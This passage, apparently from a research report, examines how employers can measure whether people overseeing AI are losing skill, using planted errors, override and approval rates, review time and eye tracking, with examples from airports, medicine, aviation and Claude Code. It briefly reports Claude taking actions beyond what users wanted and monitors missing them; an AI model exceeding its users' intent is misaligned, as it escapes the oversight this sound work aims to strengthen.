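The study also compared screeners with one another and did not test whether a screener's score falls when her skill does. Average scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year. If familiarity can raise scores, it can also hide a decline in skill. These screeners searched the scans without automated detection of explosives, so the results do not show whether planted errors work equally well when an AI system has already assessed the scan.

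### Planted errors that look planted

A planted error is a poor test if people can recognise it as one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the item seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

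The visual flaws matter less than these figures suggest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched the same images. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that correcting the angles would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. The estimate does not cover implausible hiding places, which may partly explain why screeners found planted threats more often than real ones. A screener who finds 90% of planted threats may therefore find a smaller share of real ones, though her score may still rank her correctly against other screeners.

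This problem is harder with errors in AI output, because a model told to make a mistake may make a different kind of mistake from one that has misunderstood a task. An employer can reduce this difference by planting errors that its AI system really made and someone caught, after removing any sign of the correction. But this set leaves out the errors nobody has noticed, which are the ones the employer most needs to know about.

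### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data for AI systems also missed a larger share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them.

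The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the hospital's 14 radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer:

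| | Cancers missed | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 |

The d' values follow from the two error rates. Evans and colleagues think rarity mainly makes people less willing to call an ambiguous image abnormal. That can explain only part of the gap, because with a d' of 1.79 and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in routine screening, but they missed 30%. They may also have searched less thoroughly in routine screening, although with only 50 cancers the difference in d' could be due to chance. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory cases were part of a study.

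A test in which half the items are wrong will therefore exaggerate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work. A better AI system can also lower the catch rate by itself. If an upgrade cuts the share of faulty changes from 10% to 1%, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the remaining faults, even though their skill hasn't changed. To detect deskilling, an employer has to keep the proportion of errors the same from one test to the next.

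### Knowing about the test, and what it costs

People who know they are being tested may try harder. In the mammography study, the radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case during routine work. Airport screeners know that the system is always monitoring them, and their scores still tracked their results on the covert tests. It is probably harder to make a special effort for constant, unpredictable testing than for an annual exam.

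Planted errors change the work they measure. Airports use them partly because they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. A reviewer's score may therefore overstate how well she would do without planted errors. The feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who suspects a bag and learns that the system planted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An engineer might likewise drop a justified doubt after learning that the fault she reported was not planted.

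Planted errors disrupt some jobs more than others. A screener takes seconds to look at a bag again after finding a planted threat, whereas an engineer may spend an hour tracing a planted fault, and her employer must make sure that the fault never reaches customers. Hunter and colleagues add that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They recommend discussing each drill with the people involved, and propose a trial with about 150 medical students to see whether one or two drills reduce over-reliance without worsening overall performance. Until someone runs such a trial, the benefit of drills is plausible but unproven.

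### Inattention or lost knowledge

A low catch rate has several possible causes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a "silent" defect, one that passed the automated checks. Participants often missed these defects while feeling very confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, others never produced evidence that would have revealed it, and some had the evidence but misread it. Misreading evidence suggests a gap in knowledge, but someone may run a generic check because she is in a hurry or because she doesn't know a better one.

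Attention affected whether participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but lost programming knowledge can't explain the difference, because people don't lose it during one successful task. The visible failure had probably made participants more alert.

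The mammography study suggests the same. Radiologists missed 15 of the planted cancers in routine screening. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The cancers were therefore visible to a trained radiologist. But the radiologist who found a cancer in the laboratory was often not the one who had missed it in screening, so the study does not show that every radiologist had the skill to find the cancers they missed.

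The same person has to take the follow-up test, without time pressure or a verdict from the AI. Suppose two engineers each find 8 of 20 planted faults during normal reviews. The follow-up test mixes 20 new faults of similar difficulty with 20 clean changes. The first engineer finds 17 of the faults and the second finds 9, and each rejects one clean change. The first still has the skill, and restoring her usual working conditions one at a time would show which of them lowers her score. If it falls when the AI's verdict returns, for example, she is deferring to that verdict.

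The second engineer needs another test, in which the examiner points to the faulty lines she missed and asks what would go wrong. If she can explain, she has the declarative knowledge but no longer looks in the right places, so she needs practice searching unfamiliar code. If she can't, she has lost the knowledge or never had it.

Under the EU rules, a screener whose score is too low must take extra training and then pass an image-interpretation test before returning to work. This protects passengers, but a pass after training does not show whether the screener had lost the skill or had only stopped paying attention. An employer who wants to know should also give the test before the training.

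## Override and approval rates

Planted errors take effort to prepare, whereas most organisations can easily look up how often their reviewers reject what the AI produces. If this override rate falls, a manager may conclude that the reviewers are losing their skill. The argument has five steps:

1. Reviewers override the AI less often than they used to.
2. The AI makes errors as often as before.
3. Reviewers are as ready to reject its outputs as before, so they reject the same share of correct ones.
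4. Therefore they catch fewer of its errors.
5. Therefore they have lost skill.

The fourth claim follows by arithmetic from the first three, but any of those three can easily be false. People can also catch fewer errors without having lost any skill.

### What makes up an override rate

Overrides consist of the wrong outputs that a reviewer catches and the correct outputs that she rejects by mistake:

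override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its outputs wrong. An engineer catches 70% of the errors and rejects 3% of the correct outputs. Her override rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.097, or 9.7%. Here are three ways in which things could change from there:

| | AI error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Override rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
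|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 70% | 3% | 9.7% | 30 |
| The AI improves | 2% | 70% | 3% | 4.3% | 6 |
| She catches fewer errors | 10% | 16.4% | 3% | 4.3% | 84 |
| She catches fewer errors and rejects more correct outputs | 10% | 30% | 7.4% | 9.7% | 70 |

The override rate falls to 4.3% both when the AI improves and when the engineer stops catching most of its errors, but she misses 6 errors in the first case and 84 in the second. In the last row, she misses more than twice as many errors as at the start, but her override rate is the same. This could happen if she no longer understands the code well and rejects whatever looks unfamiliar.

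The override rate also depends much more on false alarms than on catches, because most outputs are correct. When the AI gets 10% of its outputs wrong, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 0.9 points to the override rate, while a one-point rise in the catch rate adds only 0.1. When the AI gets 2% wrong, the figures are 0.98 and 0.02. At that error rate, an engineer whose catch rate fell from 70% to zero would see her override rate fall only from 4.3% to 2.9%. As AI systems improve, override rates therefore become less useful for checking whether overseers catch the remaining errors.

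An employer who knows the AI's error rate can still use the override rate to calculate the maximum share of errors that reviewers catch, because reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they override. If the AI gets 10% of its outputs wrong and reviewers override 4.3%, they catch at most 43% of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends comparing the two rates and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

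This check can reveal bad reviewing, but a bad reviewer can still pass it. The engineer in the last row has an override rate of 9.7%, which puts the upper limit on her catch rate at 97%, so she would pass although she catches only 30% of errors. The employer also needs to measure the AI's error rate independently, for example by having experts judge a random sample of outputs, because an estimate based on overrides would leave out every error the reviewers missed.

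### Counting overrides

Even establishing that overrides have fallen can be hard. Hospitals have studied the problem for more than twenty years because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and harmful drug interactions. A doctor overrides an alert by leaving the prescription unchanged. This software usually follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the doctor, like any overseer of AI, must decide whether the machine is right.

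Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed the medical records behind 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The computer log showed 200 alerts as overridden and 182 as accepted. But many doctors who seemed to accept an alert had withdrawn the prescription and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. If more doctors adopted this workaround, the logged override rate would fall even though they rejected just as many alerts.

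The set of outputs that people review can change too. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, that about half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

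The approval rate leaves out many commands that nobody reviewed. If a user exempts routine commands from approval, the commands she is still asked about will be riskier on average. She may reject a larger share of them, which would raise her override rate even though she was reviewing less. Anthropic's new default, auto mode, will have a similar effect, since an automated checker decides on most actions and the user sees a prompt mainly when the checker has blocked something.

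### When the AI changes

AI systems rarely stay the same long enough for anyone to compare override rates fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of times the company's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably had less to correct, and the drop alone doesn't show that they were paying less attention.

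This doesn't show that the staff caught the errors that remained. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and nobody tested which errors the staff could find. The data are consistent with attentive staff who had less to correct, but also with inattentive staff who missed fewer errors only because a better model made fewer.

Users of Claude Code in general have also become less likely to reject a prompt. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. In August 2026 the rate was 97%, so rejections had fallen from 7% to 3%. Between the two posts, Anthropic released new models, the product gained new users, and some existing users switched to auto mode and stopped seeing most prompts. Any of these changes could have lowered the rejection rate without affecting any user's skill.

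An employer could compare override rates within periods when the AI did not change. These periods may be too short to reveal deskilling, which probably takes months or years, while Anthropic describes Claude Code's efficiency as improving daily.

### Readiness to reject

Reviewers may also become more trusting without becoming less able. Suppose the engineer in the first example starts to require stronger evidence before rejecting an output, but can still tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before. If her sensitivity index stays at 2.4 and her false-alarm rate falls from 3% to about 0.4%, her catch rate falls from 70% to about 40%. Her override rate is then 4.3%, the same as if the AI had improved or she had lost skill, and she misses 60 errors in every 1,000 outputs instead of 30.

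How often people reject what an AI proposes depends heavily on what they are reviewing. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This difference is surely too large to be explained by skill alone. People may reject a sound plan because they would prefer to do the work differently, whereas a permission prompt for one command in the middle of a task gives them much less to disagree with.

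Public officials often agree with nearly all the risk scores they receive. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and they reportedly keep its score in about 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use another system, RisCanvi, to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and they reportedly depart from its score in only about 3% of cases.

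Low override rates are often taken as a sign of rubber-stamping, and they may well be one. But nobody can separate the overrides that corrected a wrong score from those that rejected a right one, because it is hard to tell which scores were wrong. If a prisoner with a 20% risk of reoffending does reoffend, that doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Outcomes also depend on the scores. If police protect a woman because her score is high, they may prevent the attack that would have shown the score to be right. And without a record of how officials judged similar cases before they had the system, a low override rate can't show that their judgement has declined.

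Officials may also have good reason to follow a score they doubt. If an official lowers a score and someone is killed, she will have to explain her decision, whereas an official who kept the score can cite the computer's score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a score not harm an official's career.

The same work cites Stevenson's 2018 research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. They would then have departed from the tool's advice more often, but this does not mean that their judgement had improved.

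### From missed errors to lost skill

Even a proven fall in the catch rate may not reflect a loss of skill, because the errors can become harder to find. Suppose that 80 of the AI's 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. The engineer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 70 in all. A new version of the AI makes only the 20 subtle errors. Her catch rate falls from 70% to 30% and her override rate from 9.7% to 3.5%, although she is as good as before at finding each kind of error.

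Attention also affects approval rates. In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about permissions. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

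The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is too quick to be lost skill. Fatigue or habit explains it much better, and a break might reverse it. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would make the decline look steeper than it is for any one person.

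Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to replace permission prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts poorly. The testers also had less to lose than real users, since they were not working on their own code. Anthropic did not report the testers' false-alarm rate, so they may have approved nearly everything. Still, 86% of the testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so it would be surprising if ordinary users reviewed prompts carefully.

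Anthropic was more cautious about auto mode in its earlier post. It reported that an earlier version of the automated checker had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

The 97% approval rate could not have shown how few dangerous commands users catch. Suppose that 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands and that users catch 13.6% of these. Those catches account for only 0.14 percentage points of the 3% rejection rate. If the same users caught every dangerous command and otherwise behaved as before, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to about 96.1%.

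### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Two common signs of oversight can also suggest opposite conclusions about the same users. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The approval figures alone would suggest that experience makes people careless.

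But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Users with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, and more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, partly because anyone who has to approve each action rarely needs to interrupt Claude, since they can stop it at the next prompt. But for the same reason, some of the extra interruptions may only replace rejections. Anthropic's other explanations are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more human input, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action.

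Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. An engineer who now interrupts twice as often may therefore have become more impatient rather than more vigilant.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since an increase of four percentage points is small but nearly doubles the rate. The data also do not show how any individual changed. The accounts were only a few months old, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have supervised Claude differently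 from the start. Since nobody tested these users' skills, neither the approvals nor the interruptions can show whether they were getting better or worse at finding errors.

### Checking whether overrides were right

The most obvious way to improve this measure is to have experts judge whether each override was correct. In Park and colleagues' study of drug alerts, doctors overrode 93% of the 382 alerts, but a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged that only 28 of the alerts had been appropriate for the patient. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 inappropriate alerts (96%), so most of their overrides were correct, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate ones (54%).

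Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often override, so the 93% is not an estimate for drug alerts in general. The three reviewers' verdicts are also uncertain, and the correctness of an override is a useful criterion only if experts can agree on it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.47 on whether an alert was appropriate and only 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was.

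Other studies confirm that override rates can be similar even when the share of appropriate overrides differs greatly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides were.

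In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated that about 80% of drug interaction alerts are overridden on average. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. Some of this variation must come from differences in how researchers defined "appropriate", but an administrator who knew only the override rate could not tell where in that range her hospital fell.

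Individual doctors' override rates are not much more informative. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* compared the 25 doctors who most often overrode alerts about drugs and kidney function with their colleagues. The frequent overriders overrode 95% of the alerts and their colleagues 79%, but the colleagues' overrides were only slightly more likely to be appropriate. Experts judged only 29% of the 289 sampled overrides appropriate, so the doctors with lower override rates were not a good standard for the rest.

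Researchers rarely report whether overrides were right. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported this. They point out that researchers often use override rates as a stand-in for alert fatigue without validating them. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences.

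The baseline is an improvement, but the share of appropriate responses has a serious weakness when most outputs are of one kind. In the Seoul study, 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate. A doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7% by responding appropriately to all 354 bad ones. A hospital has to score responses to good and bad alerts separately to distinguish a careful doctor from one who never reads them.

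An employer that checks only the overrides runs into a related problem. The figures below come from the four cases in the first table:

| | Share of overrides that were right | Share of accepted outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 72% | 3.3% |
| The AI improves | 32% | 0.6% |
| She catches fewer errors | 38% | 8.7% |
| She catches fewer errors and rejects more correct outputs | 31% | 7.7% |

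The share of overrides that are correct falls by about half in all three cases, including the one in which the engineer's skill is unchanged. When the AI makes fewer errors, she has fewer to catch, so false alarms make up more of her overrides. The error rate among accepted outputs distinguishes the cases much better. Experts who checked 300 accepted outputs would expect to find about 2 errors if the AI had improved and about 26 if the engineer had stopped catching most errors.

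With samples of both accepted and rejected outputs, the employer can estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate directly instead of using the override rate as a substitute. But the experts must be able to find errors that the reviewer missed, which becomes harder if everyone in the organisation relies on the same AI. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends qualitative reviews of cases alongside the numbers.

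### Overrides by AI confidence

An employer could also compare overrides of the AI's high-confidence outputs with overrides of its low-confidence ones. Suppose an AI marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 60 of those and 40 of the other 900 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects every marked output and approves the rest without reading them will catch 60% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and an override rate of 10%. On these figures, he looks almost as good as the engineer at the start of the first example.

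Separating the outputs by confidence shows that he never overrides a confident one, so he misses all 40 of the errors among them. The organisation most needs a human reviewer for these errors, because the AI gives no warning of them. If the organisation hides the AI's confidence from reviewers, they cannot use it as a shortcut, but they also lose information that would help them decide where to look.

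Comparing override rates for outputs with the same AI confidence level can partly correct for improvements in the AI. If an upgrade leaves the system with fewer uncertain outputs, the overall override rate will probably fall, but reviewers who are as good as before should still reject about the same share of the uncertain ones. This works only if outputs at a given confidence level are right as often after the upgrade as before. If outputs marked "90% confident" used to be right 80% of the time and are now right 95% of the time, reviewers should override fewer of them.

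### How far the AI changes people's decisions

The switch fraction is one of several measures that compare people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues) applies a wider set of these measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between the studies. Clinicians reading MRI scans, for example, tended to stick to their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

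Campagner and colleagues describe a measure that is especially relevant to oversight. It measures how often a person keeps the right answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. A low score suggests that she defers to the AI even when she knows better, which an override rate cannot show.

But a radiologist could lose a great deal of skill without any change in this score. Suppose she sees 100 wrong AI reports in January. Her first answer is right in 70 of these cases, and she keeps it in 63, or 90%. In December, her first answer is right in only 40 of 100 similar cases, and she keeps it in 36, also 90%. Her resistance to bad advice when she knows the answer hasn't changed, but she now gets far fewer cases right on her own.

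The fall from 70 to 40 shows up in her first answers, which are a direct test of her unaided performance, built into her normal work. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's, mainly to keep the two independent. If a hospital did this for a random sample of scans throughout the year, it could track the accuracy of first answers over time on cases of similar difficulty. Radiologists who know that the AI's answer is coming may not try as hard with their own, so the hospital would sometimes need to withhold it.

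## Time spent with the tool and time spent on review

Employers can record time even more easily than overrides. But "time" can mean the hours people spend using AI, the minutes they spend reviewing each output, or the hours they spend doing the work without AI. Each is connected to skill in a different way:

| Quantity | How it would have to be connected to skill | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
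| Hours of AI use | Use replaces practice and so causes loss, or people who have lost skill use AI more | The amount of work, and what people do with the AI |
| Review time per output | Losing skill makes reviews predictably shorter or longer | Difficulty, workload, effort and the tool itself |
| Hours of practice without AI | Practice keeps people skilled, so a fall in practice comes before a loss | The kind of practice, and who chooses to do it |

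### Hours of use

A log of hours can't show whether heavy AI use made people less skilled or less skilled people use AI more. It also leaves out the work they do without AI. An engineer who uses AI for five hours a week gets no practice coding without it if those are the only hours she codes, while a colleague who uses it for twenty may spend another twenty coding by himself.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles to study how requests for help affect learning. In each puzzle, 124 American graduates had to put six objects in the order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask a simulated AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the researchers randomly assigned people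 to have no AI, to lose 0.1 points per request, or to lose 0.18 points per request.

In the final phase, the 49 people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for the 75 who had not. Of those 75, 42 had no AI to ask and 33 chose not to use it. Starting ability doesn't explain the gap, since the published averages imply that users began at about 2.07 objects per minute and non-users at about 2.03. But people who declined help may have been keener to work out the puzzles, in which case they would have improved more anyway.

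Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem:

| Group | People | Average requests | Improvement in objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | None | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

People with cheaper help improved less, as one would expect if asking for help reduces learning. But the 95% interval for the difference between no AI and cheap help runs from about −0.3 to 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Self-selection could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the gap between users and non-users. The clearest difference is that the cheap-help group ended up slower than the other two, though equally accurate.

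Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests for help did not predict improvement once they accounted for initial ability. The share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help was a modest predictor. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end, but this relationship became uncertain when the researchers also accounted for which group people were in.

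Still, the same hours of use could build skill in one person and erode it in another. Suppose two engineers each use an AI agent for 30 hours a week. One works out the cause of a fault before asking the agent to check her reasoning. The other pastes in the error message and accepts the repair. Both log the same hours, but only the first practises diagnosis. In Shen and Tamkin's study, too, programmers who asked about concepts scored much higher than those who handed over the coding, though both groups took a similar amount of time.

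All three puzzle groups improved, so the experiment concerns learning rather than deskilling. The AI's help was also always correct, so nobody had to catch mistakes. An employer has little reason to infer lost skill from hours of use, even if software records those hours accurately.

### Review time

A reviewer may become faster because she is more expert, because her cases are easier or because she has stopped paying attention. Suppose an employer plants 20 faults among the changes that each of two engineers reviews in January, and 20 equally difficult ones in December. Neither engineer's false-alarm rate changes:

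| Engineer | Average review, January | Average review, December | Planted faults found, January | Planted faults found, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 6 min | 3 min | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Erik | 6 min | 3 min | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Dina has learned which parts of the service are fragile and goes straight to them. Erik now reads the agent's summary and checks that the automated tests passed. They spend the same amount of time on review, but Erik misses three times as many faults.

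The average review time could also halve even if neither engineer changed how they work. Suppose small changes take two minutes to review and large ones take ten. If half the changes are small, the average is six minutes. If the agent starts splitting up its work so that seven in eight changes are small, the average falls to three.

Lost skill can also make reviews longer. An engineer who no longer knows the code may have to look up what each part does. Deskilling could therefore shorten or lengthen reviews, so a change in review time is poor evidence of deskilling.

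Proposals for monitoring oversight interpret review time differently. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking how much time people spend on reviews, because a formal approval does not prove that anyone looked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) treats longer times as a warning. It proposes measuring how long staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it, since a surge of flags could overwhelm them. Both ideas are reasonable, but an employer should record reviewing time and waiting time separately, because a problem may wait two days in a queue and then get forty seconds of someone's attention.

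Too little time can make reviews worse even if reviewers keep all their skill. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that when promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are weaker. Promotion is unlikely to have reduced the examiners' skill.

*Flow-by-Flow* also gives a simple test of capacity, in which the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. A team with 80 hours a week to review 600 changes has eight minutes for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the team can properly review only 320. Ghanem likewise uses review time to check whether reviewers have enough time to decide, and tests their competence separately with planted faults.

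Review time is best used to identify reviews that were too short to be adequate. Long reviews may be inadequate too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people working with AI agents could stay busy while checking only superficial signs, such as whether the application ran. Participants also checked less when they were rushed or the stakes seemed low, for reasons unrelated to their skill.

A new tool can change review times before it changes anyone's skill. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British study in which detection software made radiologists look at polyps sooner but spend longer interpreting the scans.

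### Where reviewers look

Eye tracking can reveal differences in how people search that measuring review time would not detect. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 11 experienced endoscopy staff and 10 novices. Everyone watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with software that drew boxes around possible polyps and once without. Seventeen of the videos showed a polyp, and in the other 12 the software raised only false alarms.

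| Median per participant | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the eyes travelled | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Normal tissue mistaken for a polyp | 4 cases | 6 cases |

With AI, people's eyes travelled about 6.5% less, though they found as many polyps and took about as long to report them. In the videos with only false alarms, their eyes travelled about 11% less. Troya and colleagues suggest that people searched less because they were waiting for a box to appear, which could make them miss polyps that the software missed.

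In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists look for the software's marks instead of polyps. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say only that the result may indicate complacency.

The experiment does not show deskilling, because Troya and colleagues did not test whether months of using the software changed how people searched without it. A shorter gaze path also may not mean a worse search. The distance depends partly on how fast the eyes move, and *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slower eye movements to finding more adenomas. People who move their eyes quickly may pass over a small growth without noticing it.

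The same videos also show how strongly a polyp's difficulty affects response times. Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to detect were also among the five that people took longest to detect without it. An endoscopist who gets a run of difficult cases will slow down even if her skill has not declined.

Where people look is probably more informative than how far their eyes travel. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen and the bowel tend to find more growths and have more experience. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial that guided endoscopists' eyes towards the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with the guidance and 39.2% without it, although observation times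 were similar (8.4 and 8 minutes). The endoscopists knew when they had the guidance, so extra effort may explain some of the difference.

Employers could record similar details in other jobs, such as which files a code reviewer opens. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers corrected a wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In the 16 reviews where they let the error through, they had never looked at such a line. The same logic applies to people and programs, since neither can act on evidence they haven't seen. But a person can open the right file and still misread it, so a record of opened files cannot replace a test of whether the reviewer finds the fault.

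Measures of how people work can sometimes reveal changes that measures of their results miss. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) measured pilots' performance over a training course. The accuracy of their flight paths changed little, but the power of their control inputs, which reflects how hard they worked the controls, fell by 60% to 80%. They had learned to fly about as accurately with much less effort. If the reverse happens when pilots lose skill, their control inputs might give an early warning, but this study followed pilots who were improving.

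### Practice without automation

Ebbatson's main study tested 66 pilots who flew the Boeing 737 for a low-cost British airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine out, then broke off the landing. Their total flying hours were unrelated to any measure of how well they did, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed (a correlation of 0.44 after accounting for total flying hours).

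Ebbatson concluded that recent practice mattered more than a pilot's career-long experience of less automated aircraft. His results support this less clearly than they seem to. He reported 12 significant correlations for recent practice and 6 for career-long manual experience, but the published probabilities imply that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. With a two-sided test for both, the counts would have been 5 for recent practice and 6 for career-long experience. The airspeed result is still significant under the stricter test, however, and career-long manual experience was not significantly related to how accurately pilots held their course, altitude or speed.

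Studies at another European airline point the same way. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two groups with very different experience:

| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average career flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
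| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

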